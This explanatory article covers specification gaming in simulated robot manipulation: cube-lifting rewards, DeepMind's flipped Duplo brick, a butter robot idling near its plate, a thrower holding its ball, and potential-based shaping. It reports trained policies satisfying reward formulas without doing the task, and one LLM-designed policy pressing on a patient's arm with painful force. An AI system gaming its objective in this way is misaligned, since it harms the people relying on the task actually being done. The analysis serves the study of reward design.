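# Robot manipulation rewards computed from object state, and how learned policies satisfied them

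## Rewards computed from object state and the test applied to them

In robot manipulation, a robot arm or hand moves objects, for example by picking up a cube, opening a door, or pushing a peg into a hole. Robots now learn many of these skills through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts to increase its rewards. Much of this training takes place in a physics simulator, where a short formula often computes the reward from quantities the simulator stores about the objects, such as the cube's height. Robots trained this way have sometimes earned high rewards without doing the intended task, which researchers call specification gaming.

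*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library of simulated robot tasks, describes the usual method in four steps: build a simulated copy of the real setting, write a reward for the desired behaviour, train in simulation, and run the trained controller on the real robot. At each time step of training, the controller receives an observation and returns an action. The simulator then advances the physics by a fraction of a second and computes a reward. In the cube-lifting task from *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for the SAPIEN simulator, the observation includes the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, the position and orientation of the cube, and the offset between cube and hand. The action consists of target speeds for the joints and torques for the two gripper fingers.

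The learned rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. One attempt, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Training tries to raise the return that the policy can expect. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, give the standard form:

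```
J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ]
```

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. R is the reward, the only term in the expression that reflects what the designer wants.

### What a simulator stores about an object

A physics engine computes how a simulated object will move from its object state, which includes its position, orientation, height, velocity, hinge angles and contacts. These values have no measurement error because they define the simulated object. Reading one takes a line of code. The lifting term printed in *FOCUS* (2026), for a task in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab framework, reads the third coordinate of the object's position and gives a reward of 1.0 if it exceeds a minimum height and 0 otherwise. Checking for contact is almost as simple. *GOTT* (2026), a method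 for training robot hands, counts a finger as touching the object when the force between them exceeds 0.05 newtons.

A physical robot has to estimate the object's state. To track a yoga block on a real table, Zakka and colleagues stuck a printed marker on each of its faces and pointed four cameras at it. For a robot hand that turns a cube, they gave the policy only noisy estimates of the cube's pose during training, while a second network, used only for training, received the exact pose and velocity. Reward formulas can also use exact values. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that language models write for robots, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that checks on simulator state may use quantities the robot cannot observe.

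The speed of computing a reward matters as much as its precision. On a single data-centre graphics processor, the library's basic cube-picking task runs at about 140,000 simulated steps a second during training. Comparing two stored numbers at each step takes almost no computation, and no person could grade that many steps by eye. Speed also matters because the first reward seldom works. Zakka and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is good at finding policies that obtain reward, but that the behaviour is "often irregular in unexpected ways", so designers rewrite the formula and train again.

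### A reward for lifting a cube

An object-state reward is a reward that a formula computes from object state, as opposed to one that people or a trained model assign after looking at camera images. The SAPIEN tutorial contains a complete one for lifting a cube with 4-centimetre edges off a table. In simplified notation, with lengths in metres:

```
reach  = 1 - tanh(10 * distance(hand, cube))
height = max(0, cube_z - table_z - 0.02) / 0.02
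bonus  = 100 if cube_z > table_z + 0.04 else 0
reward = reach + height + bonus
```

The distance term `reach` is close to 0 when the hand is 30 centimetres away, about 0.24 at 10 centimetres, and 1 when the two reference points coincide. The `height` term uses the centre of the cube, which is 2 centimetres above the table at rest. The term starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the cube has risen 2 centimetres. At that point the code adds a bonus of 100 and marks the episode as finished.

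The bonus alone would be a sparse reward, given only when the whole task is complete. An untrained policy moves the arm mostly at random and almost never lifts anything, so nearly every episode would return zero and the training algorithm would have nothing to learn from. The first two terms are shaping rewards, which designers add to make learning possible by rewarding partial progress. The distance term changes as soon as the arm moves, long before the robot can grasp. This early feedback is the third advantage of object state, but it has a drawback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but may miss the intent, and rewards that match the intent but are too sparse to learn from.

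None of the three terms measures whether the cube is grasped, so anything that raises its centre by more than 2 centimetres earns the bonus. Whether tilting is enough depends on the object's shape. When the 4-centimetre cube is balanced on one corner, its centre is about 3.5 centimetres above the table, just short of the 4 centimetres required. A 10-centimetre block lying flat could earn the bonus by being stood on end. The threshold was reasonable for the cube, but the formula does not include any condition on the object's shape.

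The shaping terms can also compete with the bonus. A policy that holds the cube 1.9 centimetres up collects 0.95 per step from the height term. After 110 steps, it has collected more than it would have by crossing the height threshold immediately, because crossing ends the episode. Unless a time limit cuts the episode short, a robot gets the highest return by holding the cube just below the threshold. Training might never find this behaviour, and the example comes from a tutorial rather than a research result. SAPIEN describes such reward definitions as "usually heuristically designed".

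There is a known remedy for this particular defect. Zhang and colleagues restate a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell about shaping terms of the form

```
F = γ · Φ(s_{t+1}) - Φ(s_t)
```

where Φ, the potential, is any measure of progress that depends only on the state, such as the height of the cube. Raising the cube earns the gain in Φ, lowering it costs about as much, and holding it still earns nothing, or slightly less than nothing when γ is below 1. Over an episode of T steps the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which has no term for the time spent waiting in between. The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also tried the careless version on simulated manipulation tasks, paying the progress value itself at every step. Success rose at first and then fell, while the reward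 per episode went on climbing.

The guarantee covers only the optimal policies of the sparse reward, so it cannot repair a sparse reward that is wrong. If the best way to earn the bonus is to stand a block on end, that stays the best way after shaping. Training also often stops at a policy that is not optimal, which the guarantee does not cover. The lifting task in the robosuite library has a shaped reward with up to 1 point for reaching the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it, so a hand that grips the cube and leaves it on the table can collect 1.25 of the 2.25 points available at each step. If every small variation the policy tries loosens the grip before the cube leaves the table, gripping without lifting becomes a local optimum, where small changes only lower the reward although some quite different behaviour would earn more.

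### Language models as authors of the formula

People wrote these formulas by trial and error for decades, and language models now write them too. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. It gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and asked for a reward function as code. It drew 16 candidates per round, trained a policy under each, and ranked the candidates by a separate task score F, which on the two-handed manipulation tasks was whether the task had succeeded. It then returned the best candidate to the model, with statistics on how each of the reward's terms had changed during training, as the starting point for the next round. Over 29 environments, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. The ranking is essential because the candidates vary widely in quality. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative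 Reward Design* reran *Eureka* on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards in one round gave a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst gave one that never succeeded.

The ranking also moves the problem to F, the task score, which Ma and colleagues acknowledged might not fully match human intent. The 2026 comparison, which implements 14 methods of this family, found the same weakness in current practice. One policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether the task was done. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores on a set of tabletop tasks (0.78) but only weakly on assistive-care tasks (0.36). These figures are rough because there were only two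 raters. They may also understate the benchmark's accuracy, since a viewer cannot see contact force in a video. Some systems have no independent score. In *GenDexHand* (2025), a language model writes both the reward and the function that decides whether the task succeeded, so a single misreading of the task can affect both.

### The proxy-outcome test

Most discussions of these cases go back to a definition that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2020. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples, and the first they describe is a robot arm that flipped a brick it should have stacked.

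The proxy is the measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. The intended outcome is the state of the world that the designer wanted, stated without reference to the reward formula. Under the proxy-outcome test, behaviour counts as gaming when it satisfies the proxy but does not achieve the intended outcome. The definition is usable as a test because these two conditions can be checked separately. If a designer states the intended outcome as "I wanted the centre of the cube more than 4 centimetres above the table", that only repeats the bonus condition, and no behaviour that earns the bonus could then count as gaming.

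For the cube, suppose the designer wants the robot to hold it clear of the table, and take the bonus condition as the proxy. Four things can happen:

| | The robot holds the cube clear of the table | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The centre of the cube passes the line** | The fingers close on the cube and raise it 5 cm. The bonus pays, rightly. | The hand clips the edge of the cube, which hops over the line and falls back. The bonus pays. This is gaming. |
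| **It does not pass the line** | The fingers hold the cube 1 cm up. The bonus does not pay, although the robot has done what the designer wanted. | The fingers close on air and the cube stays where it was. This is ordinary failure. |

The bonus is the same 100 points in both cells of the top row, so they look the same in a training log. Someone has to watch the robot or measure something the reward leaves out. Zakka and colleagues did this for a cube-picking policy that worked from camera images. In simulation, success meant lifting the cube to 17 centimetres. On the real arm, they required a stable grasp followed by a lift of at least 10 centimetres. The policy managed this in all 12 trials, so height had been a good enough proxy in this case.

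A benchmark score needs the same scrutiny as a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses its own cube example to separate the two. The objective is to pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding, while the score is the share of test episodes with a successful hold. If a formula over object state decides whether a hold is successful, the score, like the reward, is a proxy for the objective.

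Designers know about the cases in the top right cell and write conditions to prevent them. *GOTT* rewards height only while the hand has a grasp, and caps that reward so that throwing the object upward adds nothing. *DEXTERA* (2026), which builds simulated training tasks from a single photograph, requires a valid grasp as well as a target height. In *COWBOY* (2026), a framework for training whole-body manipulation, a lift counts only if the object has left the table and the palm and every fingertip are within 15 centimetres of it. Such conditions can also reject good lifts, which then fall in the bottom left cell. For example, if the code measures those 15 centimetres to the centre of the object, a robot that carries a long board by one end fails the condition.

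The test does not determine whether gaming is bad. Krakovna and colleagues note that, for someone comparing learning algorithms, a policy that exploits a loophole is a good sign because the algorithm found a way to get the reward it was given. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped brick to Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They concede that they have no objective way to tell unwanted solutions from welcome ones, and the two-by-two table does not provide one. If the arm scoops up the cube on the back of its hand and keeps it there, it receives the bonus, but whether the behaviour belongs in the left or right column depends on whether "hold" meant a grip. Only the designer can decide what "hold" meant, preferably before seeing the video.

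## The brick that was flipped instead of lifted

The flipped brick that Krakovna and colleagues describe comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2017 paper by Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind. Popov's team trained a simulated arm to stack one Duplo brick on another. They mentioned the flip in a single clause, in a list of three failures that came up while they were designing the reward. Their finished policies did stack the bricks.

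### The stacking task and its rewards

The robot is a simulated Jaco, with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. Two Duplo bricks lie on a table, and the policy has to pick up the red one and place it on the blue one. An episode lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. The policy receives the positions and orientations of both bricks from the simulator, and its reward is also computed from object state.

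They trained with an extended version of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which uses two neural networks. One estimates the return that will follow an action, and the other learns to choose actions that raise that estimate. During training, the program adds random noise to each chosen action, so it mostly tries small variations on what the policy already does.

With a sparse reward, worth 1 at each step in which the red brick sat on the blue one and 0 otherwise, the policy learned nothing on the full task. The same kind of reward was enough for either half of the task alone, which meant lifting a brick above 3 centimetres or stacking a brick that was already in the hand when the episode began. To join the halves, Popov and colleagues designed what they call composite rewards:

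| Part of the task | Condition or measurement | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach brick 1 | The point where the fingertips would meet lies in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp brick 1 | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack brick 1 | The brick sits on brick 2 | 1.00 |
| Approach brick 1 (smooth) | Distance from the fingertips' meeting point to brick 1 | 0 to 0.125 |
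| Carry brick 1 to brick 2 (smooth) | Distance from brick 1 to its place on brick 2, during a grasp | 0.25 to 0.5 |

A policy does not collect these amounts together. At each step the full formula returns only the amount for the most advanced stage:

```
if stacked:                    reward = 1
else if brick height > 3 cm:   reward = 0.25 + 0.25 * (1 - tanh²(w2 * d2))
else if hand is at brick 1:    reward = 0.125
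else:                          reward = 0.125 * (1 - tanh²(w1 * d1))
```

Here d1 is the distance from the hand to the red brick, d2 is the distance from the red brick to its place on the blue one, and w1 and w2 set how quickly the reward falls off with distance. The second line appears to be misprinted. It uses the hand's position where the table and the term's definition both use the blue brick's. As printed, it would give nearly 0.5 for holding the red brick anywhere in the air, with no incentive to carry it to the blue one.

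The 1999 theorem on potential-based rewards does not cover these rewards, because a policy keeps earning them for as long as it stays in the rewarded state. They still favor finishing the stack, because a policy earns twice as much per step for a finished stack as for the best unfinished state, and keeps earning it until the episode ends. Popov and colleagues therefore treat a mean return above 100, out of a possible 150, as a sign that a policy stacks reliably.

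### Where on the brick the height is measured

The table of rewards includes a remark that the 3-centimetre height required for a grasp "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The simulator could have reported finger contacts, but the formula uses only the height as evidence of a grasp. This is sound if no brick can reach 3 centimetres without a hand around it, which depends on the point of the brick at which height is measured.

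In the appendix, Popov and colleagues define the quantity as the height of brick 1 above the table, without specifying which point on the brick to measure. The choice hardly matters if the brick stays level, since all its points rise by the same amount and the designer can adjust the threshold. But when the brick turns over, different points change height by different amounts. The centre of the underside is at table height when the brick rests normally, and it is the highest part of the brick when the brick lies on its studs. A formula that uses the height of that point therefore gives a higher value when the brick is flipped, even though the brick has never left the table.

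Popov and colleagues print neither the faulty formula nor the dimensions of the simulated brick. A real one gives an idea of the sizes. LEGO makes Duplo bricks at twice the size of its regular ones, and according to Brick Owl's *LEGO Blue Duplo Brick 2 x 4 (3011 / 31459)*, a marketplace listing, the common eight-stud brick measures 1.2 by 2.5 by 0.9 inches, or about 3.0 by 6.4 by 2.3 centimetres. For a brick of that size, three candidate reference points would have these heights above the table, in centimetres:

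| Position of the brick | Centre of the underside | Centre of the brick | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting normally | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Standing on one end | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Held level, 3.5 cm clear of the table | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

A real Duplo brick lying upside down would therefore fall 7 millimetres short of the 3-centimetre threshold. It would pass if it stood on its end. If the hand tipped it further and propped it on the top edge of that end, the centre of its underside would be about 3.9 centimetres up. So the simulated brick may have been taller than the toy, the policy may have left it propped at an angle, or the faulty version may have used a different threshold, but the published text does not establish which.

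Measuring the height of the brick's centre is no safer, because the centre rises above the height threshold when the brick stands on end, like the 10-centimetre block in the cube-lifting example. The remark about holding the brick is nearly true only for the lowest of the three points, because that point's height stays at zero in every position the brick can take on the table.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list of cases that Krakovna and colleagues drew on, includes an earlier case of the same mistake, a 2008 experiment in which a program bred simulated creatures for jumping. The program scored each creature on the height of the body block that had started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a long vertical pole and flipped over, which raised the block without a jump. In both cases the designers rewarded the height of a point that started at the bottom and did not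 account for the body turning over.

### How the accounts of the flip differ

Popov and colleagues wrote only that the agent flipped the brick because of a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick", and referred readers to a video. The detail about the bottom face had appeared by February 2018, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) described a lifting reward based on the height of the red block's bottom face. Irpan wrote that the policy learned to "tip" the block over. The list's entry on the brick credits Irpan's essay, so the later accounts may not be independent of it.

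In April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which most readers would take to mean that a higher face earned more. One reader asked why the robot had not placed the brick upside down on the blue one, where its underside would have been higher. Krakovna replied that the reward had been a fixed amount for grasping, given whenever the bottom face was above 3 centimetres. Stacking the brick upside down would have been a harder way to earn the same amount. Krakovna agreed that the wording suggested a proportional reward and planned to correct it, but the sentence on DeepMind's site still reads that way. The entry in the list correctly describes the bottom face as being "above a certain threshold".

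The reply fits the published table, which lists a fixed reward of 0.25 for a grasp and a threshold of 3 centimetres. It also helps explain the behaviour. Under a proportional reward, a policy that had learned to flip the brick would still have earned more by raising it further, which would have brought it closer to a proper lift. With a fixed reward, a flip earns as much from the grasping term as a clean lift does, and it takes less skill.

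The 2020 account also says, oddly, that the agent was rewarded for the height of the bottom face "when it is not touching the block". Here "it" probably means the red block and "the block" means the blue one. On this more charitable reading, the phrase roughly matches the published rule that the grasping reward applies only while the bricks are not yet stacked. If "it" means the agent, the phrase conflicts with the paper, where no reward formula contains a contact condition, and a grasping reward that stopped when the hand touched the brick would be useless.

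### What stacking would have earned

Krakovna and colleagues write that the flip achieved the stated objective. This is true of the grasping term but probably not of the whole reward, and the published values allow a rough comparison.

The simplest composite reward that Popov and colleagues tested gives 0.25 per step for a grasp and 1.00 per step for a stack. A policy that flips the brick at step 30 and keeps it there for the remaining 120 steps earns a return of 30. A policy that lifts the brick at step 30 and stacks it at step 50 earns 5 before the stack and 100 after it, for a return of 105. Even a policy that had already flipped the brick could set it right and start again, earning nothing in the meantime, and still get a higher return than by leaving it flipped, if it finished the stack before step 120.

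The smooth terms do not reverse the order, because under the full formula flipping the brick earns less than 0.5 per step, for a return below 64. Only severe discounting would reverse it. With a common discount factor of 0.99, the returns of 30 and 105 become about 13 and 42.

If the faulty reward resembled the published one, the flip was a local optimum. A slightly weaker push would leave the reference point below the height threshold and lose the grasping reward, while a slightly stronger one would gain nothing. To discover stacking, the policy would have to leave the brick upright, close the fingers around it and lift it, earning at most 0.125 per step until it got back to the 0.25 it already had. Small random variations are unlikely to produce that whole sequence. The full formula gives the policy more opportunity to improve on the flip, because the carrying term rises as the flipped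 brick gets closer to the blue one.

All of this is inference, because Popov and colleagues do not state which combination of rewards was in use when the brick flipped. If it was the grasping reward alone, which gives 1 per step while the brick is above 3 centimetres, flipping would have earned as much as lifting, and the policy would not have missed a higher-reward behaviour.

For Irpan, "reward hacking" implies a solution that earns more than the one the designer had in mind. The flip would not qualify by that standard, although Irpan includes it among the examples. Irpan also calls reward hacking the exception and says poor local optima are much more common. Under the proxy-outcome test, a policy can game a reward term without finding the highest return. The height term was a proxy for a grasp, and the policy got the brick above the required height without grasping it, so the flip counts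 as gaming that one term. But the case is not evidence that the best policy under the whole reward was a bad one. The faulty term created a local optimum where the policy got stuck, even though reaching the intended goal would still have earned more under the rest of the formula.

### DeepMind's fuller specification

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a better specification of the stack. Besides a high bottom face on the red block, it would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top face of the blue block. They use this example to show how easily a designer misses a condition, and do not present the specification as complete.

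The first addition rules out the flip, since an upside-down brick has its top face underneath. Standing the brick on end fails too, because the centres of the two faces are then at the same height. The alignment condition rules out a brick that is upright but in the wrong place. However, the specification does not require the robot to let go, so a hand that holds the red brick in position on the blue one until time runs out satisfies every condition. None of the conditions covers movement, so a brick that slides across the right spot on its way to the floor satisfies them for an instant. "Aligned" could also describe a brick some distance above the other.

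Two other rules for the same task fill some of these gaps. *Learning by Playing* (2018), a later paper on training a Jaco arm with sparse rewards, counts an object as stacked when it touches another object but neither the robot nor the ground. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, from a current benchmark, requires that the red cube be at the right height relative to the green one, nearly motionless, and not grasped by the gripper. Its position rule loosely allows a sideways offset of up to 3.3 centimetres between cubes 4 centimetres wide, although an upper cube more than 2 centimetres off along one side would topple. In practice, the height and stillness conditions reject such cases.

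The stacking condition of Popov and colleagues belongs in the comparison as well. It tests whether the centre of the red brick lies inside a small box at the correct place above the blue brick, measured in the blue brick's own coordinates so that the test still works if the blue brick moves. The four rules treat five possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Popov and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues | *Learning by Playing* | ManiSkill |
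|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red brick flipped, on the table | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Red brick in place, hand never lets go | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Red brick upside down on the blue one | Depends on the size of the box | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both bricks on their sides, joined as in a stack | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Red brick sliding across the right spot | Accepts briefly | Accepts briefly | Accepts briefly | Rejects |

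No column is right in every row. The two rules that accept an upside-down brick were written for plain blocks and cubes, which have no wrong way up, so this is not a fault in their own tasks. It would be a fault if someone copied the code for a task with Duplo bricks. A rule for real bricks would also need to check that the studs have gone in, which none of the four does. Simulating that connection is a separate research problem. *BrickSim: A Physics-Based Simulator for Manipulating Interlocking Brick Assemblies* (2026) addresses it and cites the 2017 experiment.

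The fuller specification would not have fixed the faulty reward either, because it describes a finished stack, and the fault was in an intermediate reward for getting the brick off the table. That reward needed a better measurement of grasping. A brick halfway to its destination is not yet aligned with anything, so if the designers had required alignment before rewarding a grasp, they would have been back to a sparse reward that the policy could not learn from.

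Later reward designs address this flipping problem in two ways. For lifting on a real arm, *Learning by Playing* measures height at the block's lowest point, so turning the block over in place earns nothing. The reward is zero below half a centimetre, rises in proportion to height after that, and reaches its maximum of 1.5 when the lowest point is more than 7.5 centimetres up. After about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, the arm lifted the block in all of about 50 test trials. ManiSkill's stacking reward instead checks the grasp at the gripper. The larger reward for carrying begins only once the simulator detects that the fingers are grasping the cube, whatever its height.

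### What worked in the end

Popov and colleagues corrected the grasping term and compared four rewards on the full task, starting each episode with both bricks on the table. With the sparse reward alone, the policy made no progress. With the 0.25 for a grasp added, it learned to grasp, but slowly. With the 0.125 for reaching added as well, it learned to grasp much sooner but did not learn to stack. It learned to stack only with the full reward, which included both smooth distance terms. They concluded that "great care must be taken when defining the reward function".

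Their second remedy reduced the dependence on the reward. Some episodes began with the red brick already in the gripper, rather than with both bricks on the table, so the policy could practise the last part of the task before mastering the first. This improved results for all three composite rewards. Even the one with only the grasping bonus now produced some policies that stacked, but the sparse reward still failed.

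This reward worked when episodes could begin at any point along a successful run. A controller that could already stack bricks ran for a random number of steps, and then the policy in training took over. Some episodes began just before success, where even random movements sometimes earned the reward, and others began earlier. With episodes shortened to 50 steps during training, every repetition of the experiment produced a reliable stacking policy within about 1 million simulated steps, or less than an hour of experience for each of 16 simulated robots. Because this reward has no grasping term, a flipped brick earns nothing, whichever point on the brick the simulator measures.

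Across 1,000 trials from random starting positions, the trained policies succeeded 99.2% of the time at grasping, 98.2% at stacking a brick already in the hand, and 95.5% at the full task. The 95.5% could include bricks that the hand was still holding in place if the team counted successes with the stacking condition printed in the appendix. The policies ran in simulation, although the team reported that early tests on a physical arm generally agreed with the simulation.

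The 1 million steps don't include those used to train the controller that supplied the starting positions. Popov and colleagues had already trained that controller, and suggest that a human demonstrator could replace it. Either way, someone has to solve the task once, with a shaped reward or by hand, before the simple reward is enough.

*Learning by Playing* removed that requirement by having the arm practise simple side tasks, such as touching or moving a block, and use what it learned to reach the sparse stacking reward. Plain DDPG failed completely on the same reward. The simpler of the paper's two methods performed well after about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or roughly 65 million steps at 360 steps an episode. This total is only loosely comparable with the 2017 one because the blocks and the learning algorithm differ, but the comparison gives some idea of why designers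 keep writing shaping rewards.

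## Robots that collect a partial reward and do not finish

The flipped brick was one of three failures that Popov and colleagues listed. In another, the arm picked up the brick properly but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In the third, the arm received its reward for a grip that was useless for stacking. These last two failures come from how the reward for one stage connects to the next, not from a wrong reference point.

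### Holding the brick instead of stacking it

The simplest staged reward in the paper gives 0.25 per step while the red brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1.00 per step once it is stacked on the blue one. Suppose the arm is holding the red brick over the blue one with 100 steps left. Holding it there until time runs out earns 25. If the arm takes 10 steps to lower it, with no reward during those steps, it gives up 2.5 and then earns 90. Stacking would earn more even if lowering the brick took 74 steps.

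The dimensions of a real Duplo brick suggest a possible source of such a gap. The studs of the lower brick fit inside the upper one, so the underside of a stacked brick is only about 1.9 centimetres above the table. If the formula measures height at the underside, the grasping reward stops while the brick is still about 11 millimetres above its stacked position. If it uses the centre of the brick's body, which ends up at about 2.9 centimetres, the gap shrinks to about a millimetre. Popov and colleagues do not say which version of the reward produced the refusal, so this is only a plausible cause.

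Since stacking has the higher return, the failure to stack must come from how the policy learns. DDPG learns to estimate returns from recorded attempts. In the early attempts, the brick drops below 3 centimetres and the reward falls from 0.25 to 0. No higher reward follows, because stacking requires accurate placement. The estimated return for lowering the brick therefore falls below that for holding it, and the policy learns to move the hand back up.

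A few lucky stacks may not be enough to stop the policy from simply holding the brick. If a failed attempt loses the brick for good, attempts must succeed more than about 28% of the time (25 divided by 90) to earn more than holding it. If the arm can recover the brick in 30 steps, the required success rate falls to about 13%. A policy early in training probably succeeds less often than either threshold, which makes holding the brick a local optimum.

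The carrying term in the full reward raises the reward for holding the brick to almost 0.5, so the arm risks losing more reward by lowering it. But the term also leads the arm to bring the brick so close to its target that a small random movement could complete the stack. Without the distance terms, the policy learned to grasp the brick but got no further. This is consistent with the policy avoiding stacking to keep the reward for holding, but the result would look the same if the policy had never completed a stack during training.

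The unusable grasp has a similar cause. The height condition gives 0.25 per step for any grip that keeps the brick up, including one that leaves it tilted or has a finger underneath, where the blue brick has to go. Only the later stacking reward distinguishes a good grip from a bad one, and a policy that has never stacked has never received that reward. Popov and colleagues note that stacking depends critically on having picked up the brick "in a sensible way beforehand". Their episodes that began with the brick already in the gripper help because the policy can learn which grips lead to a stack before it has to grasp the brick itself.

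### The robot that waited beside the plate

Holding the brick earned less than stacking it would have. In a project built with the Unity game engine, waiting could earn more than finishing. The developer trained a simulated robot to carry butter along a kitchen counter, around obstacles, to a plate. The published reward has five parts:

```
+2        butter reaches the plate (the session ends)
-2        robot hits the floor (the session ends)
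-0.05     every frame
-0.15     robot hits an obstacle
+0.075 * closeness to the plate
```

The developer had at first set the closeness weight too high. The robot drove as near to the plate as it could and stopped, which kept the session going and the reward coming in. The 0.075 appears to be the corrected weight, and the developer gives neither the original one nor the scale of the closeness measure. With c for closeness, a robot that waits earns 0.075c − 0.05 per frame. Without discounting, waiting compares with the 2 points for arriving as follows:

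| Closeness c while waiting | Reward per frame | Frames of waiting worth 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.0125 | Never |
| 0.8 | +0.01 | 200 |
| 1.0 | +0.025 | 80 |
| 2.0 | +0.10 | 20 |

The closeness reward depends only on the product of weight and closeness, so the last row also describes a robot at closeness 1 under twice the published weight. The net reward for waiting changes sign at c = 2/3. Below that, the penalty of 0.05 per frame exceeds the closeness reward, so waiting loses points.

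With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward collected forever is worth 100 times its value per frame, so waiting forever earns more than arriving immediately only if c is above about 0.93. If closeness runs from 0 to 1, the published weight is near the upper limit of the safe range. This is consistent with the developer's report that the robot performed well after the correction, but a slightly larger weight could have made the robot wait again.

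Under the original weight, the robot may well have found the best policy for its reward. If so, more training would not have helped. The arm that did not stack, however, could have earned more reward by continuing.

### A ball held and a ball touched

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Handover*, trained two robot hands, mounted on arms that faced each other, to throw and catch objects. Their reward has a term for the object's distance from a target, a term for its velocity towards the catcher, and a penalty for joint torque. They report that the thrower often kept the ball in its hand when trained without the velocity term.

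The thrower probably collected very little reward by holding the ball, although its behaviour looks like the butter robot's. The distance term is printed as exp(−20 × distance), which gives 0.14 at 10 centimetres from the target and 0.00005 at half a metre. Holding the ball therefore earns almost nothing from this term, and moving it slightly towards the target adds almost nothing. A vigorous swing increases the torque penalty, which the robot kept low by holding the ball.

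The velocity term supplies that direction by rewarding movement towards the catcher with up to 0.1 per step. It reaches this maximum at only 0.1 metres per second, assuming the simulator's usual units. With this term and a model that predicted where the object would land, the hands completed 95% of throws and catches with familiar objects in simulation. On the real robots, they completed 60% with a ball-shaped sandbag and 33% with a triangular one.

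Robots can also collect reward repeatedly through contact. In a story usually credited to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a soccer robot received extra reward for touching the ball and learned to stay beside it and vibrate against it. In a version without the vibration, from Brown University lecture slides (2024), the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs the reward for scoring. If the robot did vibrate, this suggests that the formula counted new touches, since a reward for every step in contact would have favoured resting against the ball.

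### Paying for the change in progress

Under all these reward functions except the thrower's, a robot earns reward repeatedly for the same progress. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A designer can instead reward the robot for getting closer to the goal, but must also penalize it for moving away. Klassen's slides on the 1999 theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal and received no penalty for driving away. It went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

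Potential-based shaping, the remedy for the cube held just below its threshold, does both by adding F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to every step. To find what F contributes to the return over three steps, discount each term and add them up:

```
step 0:     γ·Φ(s1)  -    Φ(s0)
step 1:    γ²·Φ(s2)  -  γ·Φ(s1)
step 2:    γ³·Φ(s3)  - γ²·Φ(s2)
total:     γ³·Φ(s3)  -    Φ(s0)
```

Each state between the first and the last contributes one positive and one negative term, which cancel, so the sum telescopes. F includes the factor γ because each state's second term comes one step later and is discounted once more.

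The total shaping reward still depends on the state in which the episode ends. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires the potential Φ to be zero in every terminal state, following a 2017 result by Grześ. *Event2Reward* (2026), which shapes rewards for simulated and real robots, follows the same rule. The total is then −Φ(s0), which depends only on the starting state s0.

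The same sum works from any later state s. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to the return from s, whatever the robot does from then on, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that this shift is the same for every policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward of any other form can make the best policy worse in some task.

For the soccer robot, let Φ be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. A new touch gives a reward of γ. Breaking contact on the next step gives −1, which becomes −γ after one step of discounting. The two rewards cancel, so the robot gains nothing by vibrating against the ball.

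The thrower's velocity term is close to this form, since velocity towards the catcher, added up over time, gives the distance the ball has moved that way. But because the term is capped at 0.1, forward and backward movements no longer always cancel. At 20 control steps a second, moving the ball forward 5 centimetres at 0.1 metres per second takes 10 steps and earns 1.0. Pulling it back at 1 metre per second takes one step and loses 0.1. Ignoring torque penalties, a hand could gain reward by repeatedly moving the ball forward slowly and pulling it back quickly. The trained hands still threw the ball, and the distance term can give up to 1 per step when the ball reaches the target.

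### The butter robot with a potential

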